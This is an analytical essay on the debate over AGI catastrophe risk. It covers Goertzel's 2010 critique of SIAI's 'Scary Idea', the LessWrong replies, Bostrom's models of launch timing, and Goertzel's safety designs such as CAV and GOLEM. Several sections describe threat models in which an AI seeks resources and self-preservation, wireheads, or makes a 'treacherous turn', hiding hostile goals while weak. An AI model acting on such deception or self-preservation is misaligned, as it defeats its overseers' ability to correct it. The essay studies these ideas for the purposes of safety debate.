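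Some of Goertzel's cosmism is about how the world works, and these claims might seem to bear on the odds of catastrophe. In 2004 he argued that joy, growth, choice and a moderate degree of compassion are "universal attractors", patterns that many complex systems tend to settle into from different starting points. He also guessed that an AGI would be unlikely to become a megalomaniac unless somebody programmed it with a lust for power. If he is right on both counts, catastrophe is less likely. But he based his argument for compassion on small tribes, where each member is more likely to survive if the others stay alive and healthy, and he admitted that it was harder to see how compassion would evolve in a large modern society. The argument applies even less to a superintelligence that doesn't need humans. And as Omohundro argued in 2008, a machine doesn't need a lust for power to seize resources.

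Goertzel presented these ideas as intuitions and proposed to test them on simple self-modifying AIs. He would have taken the slow branch of his plan if the results were unfavourable, so he did not think his values had already settled the question. He also says in the manifesto that the risk from technologies that don't yet exist is very difficult to assess, and he warns against letting hopes affect estimates of probability. Cosmism does, however, change how much a given outcome matters. A cosmist who regards artificial minds as successors will count fewer futures as disasters and accept more danger for the sake of growth. Two people could therefore agree on the probability that AGI will end the human species and still disagree about whether to build it.

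## Goertzel's 2010 case against the "Scary Idea" and the replies to it

Goertzel's cosmism left open how likely catastrophe is. He took up that question on 29 October 2010 in a blog post where he nicknamed SIAI's position the "Scary Idea". IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technologies, also published the post, and LessWrong readers criticized it in detail.

Goertzel had recently blogged about his current AGI project, OpenCog, and SIAI sympathisers had filled the comments with hopes that it would fail before it killed everybody. One of them compared building an AGI without complete certainty of its safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel doubted that this person had any direct connection with SIAI, but he had heard calmer versions of the same view from people at the institute for years.

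The Scary Idea is the claim that building advanced AGI without a design proved safe will very probably bring about an involuntary end to the human race. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in five would reject this claim but still consider AGI very dangerous. Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity and called AGI ethics a "Very Important Problem". But he worried much more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for massive destruction than about a hard takeoff.

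### An argument nobody had written down

Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the Scary Idea, and he complained that he had never seen a clear argument for it. So he put one together from four premises. First, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to care about humans. Second, human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably drift into something with little respect for ours. Third, once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it. Fourth, a takeoff from any design that isn't provably Friendly will very probably produce a system that doesn't respect our right to exist. He found the first premise "reasonably plausible" and agreed much less with the rest.

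In the LessWrong thread on Goertzel's post, one reader found it odd that he'd had to construct the argument, since his version matched what people on the site had been saying. But nobody could link to a single document that set it out. The closest was a 44-page paper by Yudkowsky on AI and global risk, and a reader who looked through it found little like the argument Goertzel had asked for.

SIAI more or less conceded the point in 2012. Luke Muehlhauser, by then its executive director, debated Goertzel by email from January to March, and LessWrong published the exchange as Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. Goertzel asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied that he had the same complaint. He planned to formalize the arguments and write up the ones for whatever he still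 believed afterward. He also stated publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him.

This was Goertzel's clearest success. SIAI's people had been telling a researcher that his work would almost certainly kill everyone, and they had not written down the argument that such an accusation calls for. That omission is weak evidence against the argument, though, since people often believe true things for reasons they have never set out. Goertzel said he would stop his work if somebody gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity, but that he would follow his own intuition over somebody else's.

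### Random minds and fragile values

In 2010 Goertzel answered the premise about random minds by speculating that enough real-world intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connectedness with the universe, which would discourage a mind from squashing others. He was no more certain of this than of its opposite. A LessWrong commenter defended a bolder version, that an AGI without empathy would forgo the gains of endless cooperation with humans. Economists have shown that a country can gain by trading with a neighbour that is worse at producing everything, but others replied that this result assumes the country can't dismantle the neighbour and build something better from the parts, which a superintelligence might be able to do.

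By 2012 Goertzel had a better answer, that nobody proposes to build a random mind. He told Muehlhauser that he had made this point to Anna Salamon of SIAI when she guest-lectured in a course he and his father taught at Rutgers University. He proposed to give an AGI goals that looked friendly and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it carefully and bring it into society. By his account, Salamon fell back on saying that the risk was still above zero and the stakes were high. He had been through much the same exchange with several others from the institute.

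Goertzel was right that we can infer little about the minds engineers will pick from the share of unfriendly minds among all possible minds. Most ways of assembling aeroplane parts produce something that can't fly, yet aeroplanes are safe enough that people board them. But the pessimists' argument requires only that builders try to give an AGI good goals and fail. One LessWrong reader asked, in effect, why Goertzel expected to succeed. The reader doubted that researchers would unconsciously keep an AGI within the safe part of the space of possible minds. Without a reason to expect that, the premises about random minds and fragile values already make a bad outcome likely.

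Goertzel's case rested on combining a human-like design with a good upbringing. Upbringing works on children because they are born with brains that respond to it, so the builders of an AGI would first have to give it whatever makes children responsive. He may have thought that OpenCog would provide this, but he doesn't explain how in either the post or the dialogue, which is the largest gap in his case.

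Goertzel responded to the claim that human value is fragile by arguing that our values have changed a great deal over history, already take many forms, and will go on evolving alongside AGI, so they must be fairly robust. A LessWrong reader objected that those changes took generations, at a pace set by people who dislike changing their minds, whereas an AGI with access to a chip factory might act within weeks. The reader compared human values to a mountain, which is robust to weather but not to falling into the sun.

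The two sides also meant different things by "fragile". Goertzel asked whether humanity keeps recognisable values as its culture changes, while Yudkowsky asked what happens if a superintelligence receives an incomplete copy of them. His 2009 example was boredom. A machine that shared all our values except the wish for variety might fill the future with one perfect experience, repeated forever. The history of changing human morals doesn't bear on this, because people with the full set of human values were there at every stage and could object.

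This is the weakest of Goertzel's answers to the four premises, and later in the post he even gives his opponents an argument. He describes human value as "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", something that people grasp mostly through experience and empathy and can't easily put into words. He meant this as an objection to formal proofs of safety, but another LessWrong reader noticed that it is also one of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting programmers to get values wrong.

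### Takeoff and what comes out of it

Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but that nobody could estimate the odds with much confidence. He thought it very unlikely before some AGI had "very obviously" shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual, so people would have time to study such systems while they were still weak.

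A LessWrong critic compared this with nuclear fission. Physicists took years to work out how to produce a chain reaction, but the reaction is over in an instant, and understanding the bomb would not have protected a Manhattan Project scientist in Hiroshima. The comparison is fair about the moment of takeoff, but Goertzel was talking about the years before takeoff, when people who understand the danger can still choose not to trigger it. His argument depends on whether they would make that choice.

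A few days after Goertzel's post, a LessWrong member asked SIAI to state its reasoning in numbers, in *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010). One argument in the discussion was that a hard takeoff is likely if most of the difficulty of AGI comes before the first working prototype. In that case, a few people in a basement might stumble on the last missing insight and have no money for safety. Researchers who struggle with the problem every day tend to expect something more like the Manhattan Project, with a budget for precautions. Others replied that first prototypes usually accomplish little and may take decades to matter, even for machines that help make their own successors, such as computers.

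Goertzel had no strong sense of how a takeoff would end if it started from an AGI that seemed friendly but hadn't been proven so. He thought the odds would depend on features of the system that researchers would identify by experimenting with early AGIs. Declining to estimate the odds is enough to reject the Scary Idea, but it gives no reason to think such a takeoff would be safe.

Goertzel went further in his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, when they discussed a machine that wants to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this goal "stupid" and out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by human standards, and he doubted that the machine would change its goal, since the change would be a loss by the machine's own standards. Goertzel answered that such a machine may be impossible. He argued that pursuing explicit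 goals takes a lot of computation, so a real intelligence probably runs partly on unconscious processes shaped by its surroundings, and its goals will drift. He suspected that they would drift away from stupid ones. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, but said that SIAI had none for the opposite.

According to comments under the dialogue, the drift Goertzel expected might stop during a hard takeoff, when an AI comes to understand its own workings and fixes its goals permanently. It would do so because a successor with precise, permanent goals would serve its present aims better than one whose goals wander. Even if an AI's goals did drift away from Mickey Mouse, they wouldn't necessarily drift towards a world with people in it. Goertzel relied on a feeling about the cosmos for that part of his argument, and here his cosmism does seem to have affected his estimate of the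 odds.

He also rejected Omohundro's argument that almost any advanced AI will try to protect itself and gather resources. He thought it applied only to a population of AIs competing with one another, as in evolution. This is a mistake, because a machine built to prove theorems will prove fewer if somebody switches it off, even if it has no rivals. His better objection was that real minds may not pursue fixed goals as strictly as the argument assumes.

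Another commenter on the dialogue thought the dispute arose because LessWrong's regulars pictured AGI as a computer program, while Goertzel pictured it as something at least partly like a person. In the commenter's view, the regulars tended to assume without argument that an AGI would not be person-like enough to act reasonably, which gave Goertzel's side some grounds for scepticism. But Goertzel had not shown that the first AGIs would resemble people either.

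### Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil

Goertzel claimed, without giving references, that most other knowledgeable futurists closely familiar with SIAI's views also rejected the Scary Idea, and he named Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil. Within days, the LessWrong member who asked SIAI for numbers repeated all three names and said the institute ought to explain why they disagreed with it.

The claim holds for Hanson, an economist. According to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he and Yudkowsky argued at length in late 2008 about the likelihood of a hard takeoff and the need for a theory of Friendliness. They debated again in June 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that Yudkowsky defended the claim that whoever starts an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much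 larger part of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did, and that he opposed it. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, though Hanson thought one could probably infer little about him from this result.

Bostrom's views are harder to use in Goertzel's favour. When a LessWrong reader asked for a source, another could offer only an earlier paper in which Bostrom urges caution. In the discussion of *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, somebody recalled that he put the existential risk at around 20 per cent if AI arrived by 2100. If that is right, Bostrom did reject the Scary Idea, because 20 per cent is far below "very probably", but he also considered AI the most likely known existential risk. Goertzel could cite him against the claim that disaster was almost certain, but hardly in support of going ahead.

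The only source for the claim about Kurzweil is Goertzel, who repeated it to Muehlhauser in 2012, again without a reference. Kurzweil's public optimism about the Singularity makes the claim easy to believe.

### Proof or experiment

Goertzel also argued that nobody could meet SIAI's condition for going ahead. A mathematical proof holds only under its assumptions, and a real computer obeys physical laws that scientists keep revising. He added, facetiously, that no proof can rule out aliens waiting to eat us once we reach an IQ of 333. His more serious objection was that proving an AGI will achieve some goal is of little use until somebody can state "safety" as a precise goal. Even then, he very much doubted that one could prove a practical AGI would stay close to its original aims, because he thought that general intelligence on limited hardware requires some basic unpredictability. He considered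 his own GOLEM design a possible exception, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

He was largely right about this, and nobody has since proved any broadly capable AI system safe in the sense he was discussing. But it is an odd argument for building one. Several LessWrong readers drew the opposite conclusion, that if nobody can show AGI to be safe, nobody should make it. One of them argued that the lack of a known good option doesn't make an option of unknown quality good. Another noted that there is a lot of room between a formal proof and hoping for the best, and complained that AI researchers published everything and took no precautions. Goertzel's argument works against a demand for certainty, but it doesn't establish how much evidence a builder would need, and he never named an amount.

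Goertzel still planned to learn from early systems before deciding how to proceed, as he had proposed in 2004, but now he had in mind artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video-game characters and robot butlers. Humanity would then decide together whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny", much like the earlier AI Big Brother. A believer in the Scary Idea has to reject even the toddlers, since one of them might rapidly become far more intelligent. Some programmers on LessWrong could not imagine trusting a program that nobody had ever run, while others replied that running it was dangerous.

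Goertzel's position in that exchange has held up better for systems well below human level. Developers have since built and studied many increasingly general systems, and none has jumped from modest ability to superintelligence. This offers limited reassurance, because Goertzel himself placed the danger of a takeoff at the level of a highly intelligent human and above.

A different weakness of the plan is that Goertzel offered a pause as something humanity might choose later, with better knowledge, but was certain in the same post that the human race would never voluntarily halt technological progress. If he was right, humanity would not really have that choice. He also conceded that "nasty people" might take the early AGIs and hastily build a superhuman one. A LessWrong reader asked whether this was really any different from the Scary Idea, since there is always at least one idiot who won't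 stop. Another answered that it was, because people can build a technology whose danger lies in misuse and control who gets it, but nobody can be allowed to start a nuclear reaction that might set fire to the atmosphere. The distinction is sound, but controlling access would be hard for Goertzel in particular, because OpenCog was open-source and he wanted the work to proceed openly.

Goertzel had a stronger argument against stopping alone, since everyone else would have carried on if he had given up OpenCog in 2010. One reader suggested that risk follows a U-shaped curve, because a project with too little rigour ends in disaster and one with too much lets a less careful project finish first.

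### How small a risk is small enough

Goertzel wrote that pointing out a frightening possibility is very different from showing that it is likely. He gave no probabilities, so the numbers here are illustrative. If a hard takeoff has a 0.9 probability of happening and a 0.9 probability of causing extinction if it does, the chance of extinction by this route is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the Scary Idea is true. If both probabilities are 0.3, the chance is 0.09, and the Scary Idea is false. Someone who merely doubts each step should therefore find the conclusion unlikely, although the possibility of extinction without a hard takeoff would raise both totals.

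Much of LessWrong's reply relied on multiplying the chance of extinction by the number of people who would die. A 9 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 720 million expected deaths, and hardly anyone would board an aeroplane with those odds. In the discussion of *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, one commenter calculated that even a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everybody was as bad as killing 6.5 million people for certain. Another replied that the same multiplication applies to the benefits, so if the machine also has a 0.2 per cent chance of saving all of humanity, the crime is not switching it on. A third said that this argument fails if more work could improve the odds first.

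Some readers thought that reasoning from small probabilities and enormous stakes was just Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of heaven makes belief in God a good bet. A defender answered that the comparison doesn't fit, because things with a 1 per cent chance happen quite often. That seems right at 1 per cent but much less clear at one in a billion. A related argument is that uncertainty is itself the reason for alarm. The economist Martin Weitzman had shown, for climate change, that if we are unsure enough about our models, the expected loss can become infinite. His critic Jim Manzi replied that by this logic, people who knew nothing should spend everything they have on the danger they understand least.

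Goertzel joined the discussion and predicted that a formal version of the argument would have such uncertain inputs that almost nothing would follow from it, so it would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency. Somebody replied with a more pointed question. If his design turned out, to nearly everyone's surprise, to be close to producing an artificial toddler, would that make a good long-term outcome for the world more or less likely? A person could reject the Scary Idea and still not know the answer, which somebody deciding whether to fund OpenCog would have needed.

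### "Killing my grandma"

Goertzel answered the Holocaust comparison by saying that people who avoid creating beneficial AGI because of speculative fears are "killing my grandma". He argued that advanced AGI would surely help to cure diseases and extend life, so more people die with each year of delay.

Each percentage point of extinction risk represents roughly 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), or 62 million a year. If AGI would immediately end all these deaths, delaying it by a year would be worth it only if the delay removed more than 0.78 of a percentage point of extinction risk (62 divided by 80). If AGI would prevent half of them, the threshold would be 0.39 of a point, and if a tenth, about 0.08. A ten-year delay that removed five points would save 400 million expected lives.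 It would also lead to 620 million preventable deaths if AGI could abolish death, or 310 million if it could prevent half of all deaths, so whether the delay would save lives overall depends on how good one thinks AGI would be at medicine.

Delaying AGI loses fewer expected lives when the risk is higher, because an AGI that kills everyone would cure nobody. With the earlier risk figure of 0.81, there is only a 19 per cent chance that anybody will get the cures, so a year's delay loses at most about 12 million expected lives. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.15 of a percentage point. With a risk of 0.09, it has to lower the risk by about 0.7 of a percentage point. The grandmother argument is therefore strongest for people who already agree with Goertzel about the risk, and it should hardly move anyone who believes the Scary Idea.

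Bostrom's working paper examines the same trade-off much more thoroughly. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, and he counts only people who already exist. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, everybody keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper as accepting a "non-zero chance" of the death of the species, which understates how high that limit is. But the limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, it would be 33 per cent.

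A choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting for safer methods. In Bostrom's next model, safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate r from a starting level p₀. People die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Putting the two illustrative risks into his formula gives these delays:

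| Share of the remaining risk that a year's work removes | Best delay at a starting risk of 81% | Best delay at a starting risk of 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | none |
| 1% | 15.5 years | none |
| 10% | 14 years | none |
| 50% | 4.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |

Long delays make sense when the initial risk is high and safety work is moderately effective. If safety work achieves almost nothing, waiting is pointless, and if it achieves a great deal, a short wait is enough. Someone with doubts like Goertzel's would usually launch AGI at once, while a believer in the Scary Idea would usually wait for years, but not centuries.

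However, the formula overstates the harm of waiting because it sets m₀ at 1/40, meaning that one person in forty dies each year. The real figure is about one in 130, because so many people are young. With the real death rate, the best delay at a 9 per cent risk and 10 per cent yearly progress rises from zero to about three and a half years. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future, or would not gamble the life they have on a much longer one. These generally lengthen the delays somewhat, while a better quality of life after AGI shortens them.

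The answer depends most on whether future people count. If 800 billion people will live after us provided humanity survives, then cutting extinction risk by a hundredth of a percentage point saves 80 million expected lives, more than a year's deaths. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated that for a utilitarian who counts everyone equally, cutting the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over ten million years. He has not retracted this. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. In a preface to the version posted there, he explained that he had set aside, perhaps for good, the analysis from the standpoint of reducing existential risk.

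One of Goertzel's arguments for speed still applies even if future people count. He thought that AGI might protect humanity from its other inventions, and we remain exposed to them while we wait for it. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk from AGI against these other dangers and was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. In a model of this kind, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year raises the chance of a safe launch by more than the other dangers lower the chance of surviving until then. If those dangers have a one in a thousand chance of ending humanity each year, a year's delay has to cut AI risk by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. To argue for haste on these grounds, Goertzel needed to show that nanotechnology, biotechnology and the rest were at least that dangerous, or that safety work was nearly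 useless, and he showed neither.

Bostrom's practical advice resembles Goertzel's 2010 plan. He would move quickly until AGI exists and then be ready to pause, typically for months or a few years, because researchers learn most about safety once they have the real system to examine. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret or military programmes, and he denies that his models imply any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

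Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want AGI sooner than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. By this reasoning, Goertzel's grandmother would want AGI sooner if she thought only of herself. But Bostrom adds in a footnote that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer to go more slowly.

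## Goertzel's own safety proposals and his answer to Bostrom, 2010–2016

Goertzel wanted to learn about safety mainly by experimenting with early AGIs, but he also tried to work some of it out beforehand. In March 2010, seven months before he attacked the Scary Idea, he posted two safety designs on his blog, and he added more proposals over the next six years. Like Yudkowsky, he thought the builders of a superhuman AGI would have to give it good goals and find a way for it to keep them while it rewrote its own code, but he did not think they should wait for a proof.

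### Whose wishes an AGI should follow

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) had proposed a way to choose an AGI's goals. The AGI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become the people they wish they were. It would then act on the wishes that agree, rather than on a moral code written by its programmers. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and a more mature Fred would be horrified, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

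In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), Goertzel retold the story using a wedding. Fred wants to marry Susie, supposedly because she is smart and sexy, but really because she reminds him of his mother. A more mature Fred would be disgusted by this. Still, few people would be grateful if a machine called off their wedding for this reason. Goertzel also pointed out that Fred's experiences could turn him into many different people, so an AGI would have to choose among the future Freds or average them. He also thought that part of what makes Fred human is finding out for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way.

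Goertzel's alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV), starts from what people want and believe now. He calls a person's goals and beliefs together a "gobs", because what a goal means often depends on beliefs. A program then searches for a single gobs that is logically consistent, compact, similar on average to those of the whole population, and well supported by evidence. One way to combine the four measures is a weighted sum:

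score = w₁ × consistency + w₂ × compactness + w₃ × average similarity + w₄ × evidence.

The choice of weights can decide which candidate wins. Suppose two candidates tie on consistency and compactness. The first scores 0.8 for similarity and 0.4 for evidence, because it includes a popular mistake, and the second scores 0.6 for similarity and 0.9 for evidence. The second wins only if evidence gets more than two-sevenths of the combined weight of similarity and evidence. Goertzel left open the weights, the kind of average and the definition of evidence, and called this "a feature not a bug" because different groups could argue for different settings. But people who disagree about values will disagree about the settings for the same reasons.

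CAV has the advantage that it could be tested on simple programs. In earlier experiments with a probabilistic reasoning system, Goertzel had found that repairing an inconsistent set of beliefs by replacing one belief at a time sometimes led to a set very far from the original, even though a consistent set existed close by. He suspected that extrapolating a person's wishes could go wrong in a similar way, though he granted that the two processes are not the same.

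CAV's main weakness is that it takes people as they are. Goertzel admitted that it would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV. CAV would correct a prejudice that rests on a factual error, but a widespread taste for cruelty might survive. A commenter, Ed Porter, added that the strength of people's wishes matters too, since most people think it fair for something vital to a minority to outweigh a majority's mild preference. Another, Tim Tyler, asked what would happen if AGI arrived before anyone could scan brains to find out what people want. Goertzel suggested that an AGI already inclined to please people could invent the scanners. Tyler replied that this assumes a solution to the original problem. He was right, because anyone who can build an AGI that pleases people in acceptable ways has already solved most of that problem.

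### GOLEM

Five days later, Goertzel turned to the problem of preserving an AGI's goals as it modifies itself. He had written about "goal drift" before, in Goertzel (2008), where he warned readers that his equations proved nothing. He described his new design in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010). Its first name came from a friend's joke that a self-modifying AGI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it change and keep nagging it about its original goals. Goertzel soon renamed the design GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture) and published a fuller account in Goertzel (2014), *GOLEM*.

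GOLEM is a fixed frame around an AI that can change. A Historical Repository stores what the system has done and observed. A Searcher looks for new programs that might run the system. For each candidate program P, a Predictor estimates how likely P is to lead to each possible future W, and a hard-wired Tester checks the Predictor by seeing how well it would have predicted the past. The Goal Evaluator, which is the parent in the joke, gives each future a score U(W) for how well it fulfils the goal. A fixed Metaprogram then chooses the program with the highest value of

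Σ Pr(W | P) × U(W),

which is the average score of the futures it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. This becomes the Operating Program and controls what the system does until the Searcher finds a better one. The Metaprogram also uses the Searcher to find better Predictors and better Searchers, so the whole system can become much more intelligent.

The goal is supposed to survive because the Goal Evaluator is separate from the programs being replaced. Preserving the frame is also one of the goals, so a program that would tamper with the frame gets a low score. Tyler asked how Goertzel would stop the system from "wireheading", or seizing control of its own reward. Goertzel answered that the system could do this only by altering the frame or the parent, so a proof that the frame stays the same would also cover wireheading.

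Goertzel's conjecture was unproven, and it assumed that nobody interferes with the hardware and that the Goal Evaluator works correctly. The second assumption is a large one, because the Goal Evaluator has to judge futures that no human has imagined, including ones that a much cleverer mind has thought up. If engineers make it self-improving too, it needs a parent of its own, and the series has to end with a human, a CAV program or fixed code. Goertzel recognised this. He thought that preserving a precisely defined goal was probably not so hard, and that the really hard problem was updating goals as the world changes without losing their "spirit". If CAV supplied the goals, he expected them to move away from those of present-day humans, because the AGI would change the people it consulted.

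Goertzel said in October 2010 that GOLEM would need far too much computing power to be practical. It would have to predict the consequences of every program it considered, and there are about 10³⁰¹ different programs just 1,000 bits long, about as much data as two short lines of text. A related design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. According to *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), its search for rewrites would probably take too much computation to carry out, and Goertzel called the machine "obviously infeasible". GOLEM could take shortcuts in its search, but he did not know how strong his assumptions would then have to be to prove anything interesting about it. A version that could be built may therefore lack the guarantee that made GOLEM attractive. Developers have since mostly accepted working without such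 a guarantee. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) reports that practical self-improving systems built on language models test their changes instead of proving them safe.

### Nine ways to improve the odds

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who worked with him on OpenCog, hoped to make AGIs "significantly more likely than not" to be Friendly, but gave up on guaranteeing it.

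The first two ways concern moral education. Goertzel and Pitt argued that engineers should build an AGI that can hold ethical knowledge in as many forms as people do, so that it can remember similar cases, reason about principles, form decent habits, and mirror the feelings of others. People should then teach it in ways that suit its stage of development, so that it learns to share with playmates before it studies theories of justice. Goertzel and Pitt planned to start with OpenCog characters in a video game, where human players would reward or scold them.

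For the third way, stable goals, they departed from the human model because people drop their goals, pursue several conflicting ones at once, and often abuse power when nobody can restrain them. They proposed giving an AGI a few explicit top goals from which it would derive the rest. This fits awkwardly with the plan to educate it like a child, because by their own account human empathy has roots in a parent's touch and shared breathing during infancy, which a robot would lack. They also admitted that the drives of their existing OpenCog characters, such as energy, certainty and company, had not been chosen to promote friendliness.

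The fourth way is to keep early self-improvement slow by giving the AGI a strong wish to consult people before it changes itself, but a rival without this wish could improve faster. The fifth is to link the AGI closely to the "global brain" of people and computers, so that it can learn values from a large part of humanity. Much of what people write online is abuse, so the sixth is to bring opponents into deeper conversation. Goertzel and Pitt based this on a method in which people with opposed views imagine possible futures together in detail, which had helped South Africans find a peaceful way out of apartheid. They wanted the result to be a blend in which everyone recognises enough of their own view, and they renamed CAV "Coherent Blended Volition" because readers kept taking it for an average. Nobody has shown that this would work for billions of people, some of whom want others to have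 no say.

The seventh way is to create a community of AGIs that can restrain any member that goes wrong. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that this would give no protection if one member went through a hard takeoff and its ethics changed in the process. The last two ways are to develop ethical theory alongside the software, and to build advanced AGI soon, before computing becomes so plentiful that careless groups can succeed by brute force. The argument for building soon works only if careful groups are ahead and stay ahead without giving up the slow self-improvement that Goertzel and Pitt also recommend.

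Goertzel and Pitt did not try to estimate how much their proposals would help. They also set a low target, which an AGI with an 80 per cent chance of being Friendly would presumably meet. An unfriendly AGI would not necessarily kill anyone, but most people would want better odds than that before anyone switched the AGI on.

They compared this with a world in which AGI development continues, because they thought governments would not ban it. Before a breakthrough, officials couldn't tell dangerous research from ordinary software, and a workshop of a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on definitive tests of progress. After what they called an "AGI Sputnik moment", when everyone could see that human-level AGI was close, the benefits would be so obvious that at least some countries would refuse to give them up. These are reasons to doubt that a ban would happen, but they don't show that an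 enforceable ban would be a mistake.

### The dispute with Bostrom

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the case against building AGI to a much larger audience, including Bill Gates and Elon Musk. He had already set out its two main premises, the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The second is a more careful version of Omohundro's argument about self-preservation and resources.

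The book adds two ways for good intentions to fail. In a "perverse instantiation", an AGI does what its instructions say but not what its makers meant. For example, an AGI told to make us smile paralyses our faces into grins. If it is also told not to touch the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. In a "treacherous turn", an AGI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. Bostrom therefore considered restricting the research to a tightly controlled international project, whose scientists might have to live in isolation.

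*Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015) called Bostrom's book excellent but one-sided. Goertzel reduced the position he attributed to Bostrom and Yudkowsky to six claims. He agreed with the first four: that superintelligence is possible, that self-improving machines are a likely route to it, that humans will find its future very hard to predict, and that an AGI free to modify itself will probably abandon the human-friendly goals it started with. He agreed "partly" with the fifth, that it will most likely adopt goals with little in common with human values, and "not so much" with the sixth, that this would quite likely end the human race.

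Anyone who makes these large concessions needs a reason to expect that an AGI with new and possibly alien goals will leave people alive. Goertzel suggested that such minds might go elsewhere and ignore us, but he thought we could predict this no better than ants can predict whether settlers on a new continent will destroy their nests. Settlers do destroy many nests, though the ants survive as a species.

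Goertzel's main complaint was that Bostrom treated possible outcomes as likely without much argument. The laws of thermodynamics, he wrote, allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, but nobody worries about this. He agreed that a superintelligence could in principle want nothing but paperclips, but he thought the useful question was which goals real minds, taught by people and living among them, would probably have. He noted that Bostrom titled a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" but argued in it only that doom was plausible.

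Bostrom, however, needs the orthogonality thesis mainly to answer people who think a sufficiently intelligent mind is bound to be good, and the mere possibility of an intelligent mind with bad goals refutes them. The chicken is also a poor comparison, because physicists can calculate that it is extremely unlikely, whereas nobody can calculate the odds of an AGI with dangerous goals. Goertzel made a similar point against Bostrom's claim that a "broad spectrum" of agents would seek power and resources, asking whether that meant 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent. His own estimate, which he presented as subjective, was that the odds of AGI killing everyone were "not that high".

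Goertzel proposed to study treacherous turns in AIs below human level. Such experiments could show which designs tend to deceive, but good behaviour in a weak AI is little evidence that it will keep behaving well. Suppose the odds are four to one that an AI is sincere. A sincere AI and a patient, treacherous one would both behave well while weak, so after years of good behaviour the odds would still be about four to one. The experiments would be informative only if researchers could catch AIs too unskilled to hide their intentions, convince an AI that it was already strong, or inspect its internal workings.

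### Minds that outgrow their goals

Goertzel also thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky were wrong to model a mind as something that maximises a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. He preferred the "open-ended intelligence" of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, two researchers at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. They describe intelligence as a process in which many different agents interact, resolve their local differences, and so form larger groups that themselves act as individuals. No goal fixed in advance directs or limits this process. Weinbaum and Veitas find it in evolution, brains, beehives, slime moulds and human societies. Their account resembles the psynet model of mind that Goertzel had used at Webmind.

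Such a mind changes its goals as it grows. A developing child becomes interested in different things as well as getting better at obtaining what it wants. Goertzel grants that a utility function could be found to fit whatever a person does, but compares this to the epicycles that ancient astronomers kept adding to their model of the heavens. He expected even OpenCog, which has explicit goals, to be only guided by them, and thought its first goals might serve as scaffolding for later ones. A superintelligence that only ever wanted paperclips, like the Mickey Mouse machine he had debated with Muehlhauser, would never have developed in this sense.

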